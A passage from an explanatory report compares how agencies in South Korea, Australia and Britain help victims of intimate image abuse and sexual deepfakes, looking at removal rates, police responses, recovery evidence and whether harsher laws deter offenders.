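Most of the images still online are on foreign platforms that refuse removal requests. British internet providers can block a site's child abuse or terrorist material, but the law does not treat intimate images of adults the same way. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in 2026, provides for a register of confirmed images and requires companies to share their hashes. The helpline had asked for this, but it is not yet clear whether the register will lead to blocking.

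The 94% also leaves out images that nobody could report. Email, texts and private messages made up 19.6% of the places where clients' images had been shared. Another 39 reports concerned pictures that were intimate in the client's culture but not in British law, such as one of a woman without her usual hijab.

| | South Korea's centre | eSafety | Revenge Porn Helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | The state | The state | A charity |
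| Power to order removal | No, but it can ask a regulator to block a site | Yes, within 24 hours | No |
| Latest full year | 10,637 victims | 6,279 complaints | 4,390 direct contacts |
| Fakes | 1,616 cases | 52 complaints | 63 reports |
| Stated success rate | 71.5% of requests | 98%, basis unclear | Over 94% of images reported |

The last row is a poor guide to which agency does best. An agency that keeps asking hostile sites to remove images will have a lower rate than one that deals mostly with Instagram. Half of the Korean centre's work is with illegal sites, so its lower figure may partly reflect greater effort.

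The row on fakes is harder to interpret. Korea had a national scandal and has search software, and its centre uses a broad category. Mortimer thinks the British number is far too low, because people who make fakes often want to impress each other, and the women shown never find out.

The helpline's report doesn't give a budget. It names the charity Comic Relief as the funder of the helpline's chatbot, which held 20,396 sessions in 2025. It also describes a pilot scheme with the Foreign Office that will help organisations in other countries get images removed.

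### What victims want, and whether they recover

People who come to eSafety "consistently tell us that swift content takedown is their main concern". Mortimer likewise says that many clients just want the images gone so that they can move on. This is good evidence about the people who contact these services, but both services exist to remove images, so someone who wants an apology, compensation or a conviction may never contact them.

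Victims can also go to the police, but the experience is often bad. Of 320 helpline clients who had already gone to the police, 244 (76%) called it negative because officers were unsympathetic, did nothing or used language that blamed them. People with a complaint about the police may be more likely to seek help elsewhere, so the national figure could be lower. Only 4% of those who contact the helpline go on to report the abuse to the police. In South Korea, a government survey found that "secondary victimization", the further harm done by other people's reactions, remained high even as sexual violence declined overall (Jung, 2026, *Digital sex crimes by intimate partners increase share of total, report finds*).

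Offenders may keep the pictures even after a conviction. Mortimer's list of 2025 press coverage includes a Guardian report that British abusers had been allowed to keep devices containing explicit images.

Evidence on recovery is fragmentary. Helpline staff recorded 225 clients whose existing mental health problems had become worse, about twice as many as in 2024. They also recorded suicidal thoughts 50 times, down from 83, and disruption at work 36 times. The helpline began collecting these details only in 2024 and relies on what clients choose to mention, so changes from year to year mean little.

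The number of new victims at the Korean centre fell by 10.3% in 2025, while the number receiving continued help rose by 26.3%. About 4,800 of the 10,637 victims helped that year had come to the centre in an earlier year. This could be a sign that the centre keeps supporting people, but it also means that the problem had not ended for thousands of them. The centre attributes the rise in continued help to images that keep recirculating.

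No published study appears to follow the same victims for years after their first report. The agencies could all start one, because they already know who asked for help and which images came down. They could ask willing clients the same questions after six months and again after two years, then compare those whose images had been removed with those whose images were still up. The groups would differ in other ways, because the worst cases tend to have the most copies, but even a rough answer would be better than a removal rate alone. Hwang and colleagues regard deletion as the most critical help a state can give, but they also say that it is not enough for recovery and that civil society groups provide most of the long-term counselling.

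### Whether punishment deters

South Korea has gone further than most countries in punishing people who view sexual deepfakes. Since October 2024, anyone who knowingly possesses, buys, saves or watches one has faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. Making or distributing one carries up to seven years, even if the maker never meant to share it. The law therefore covers the man in Öhman's example, who makes a fake and keeps it to himself, although it can be enforced against him only if someone finds out.

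The evidence on whether this has deterred people consists of counts of cases and videos. The centre's synthesis cases grew by 227% in 2024 and by 16.8% in 2025. Deterrence could explain the slowdown, but so could the scandal passing its peak. However, Yonhap's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos had come before the media regulator for review by August 2026, already above the total for 2025. Some of that rise may be due to better searching, since the centre expanded its AI system in the same year.

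Police figures have the same weakness. A crackdown in 2025 led to 3,557 arrests and found 1,553 deepfake offences, 35.2% of the online sex crimes detected (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). Creating a new offence and expanding policing both raise such numbers, even if offenders' behaviour doesn't change. To isolate the effect of the law, researchers would need a comparison, such as similar offences that the law didn't change or a neighbouring country with the same apps.

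Many of the offenders are children. Teenagers made up 46.9% of the 1,506 suspects in a 2026 crackdown (Seoul Shinmun's *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반이 10대* (2026)). A 15-year-old boy who makes a fake to amuse a group chat may not know the maximum sentence. Speakers at an Amnesty International forum in Seoul in August argued for more education alongside policing. Baek and Park describe a culture among young offenders in which breaking a taboo is part of the appeal. If they are right, a ban could add to that appeal.

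Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Korea still needs to get much better at catching offenders. In 2025 the centre recorded 3,088 cases in which the victim could not say who was responsible, 21.1% more than the year before, and police at the forum said that overseas platforms made offenders harder to punish. In February 2026 Britain made it a crime to create such images, but so few victims go to the police that most people who break the law probably have little to fear from it.
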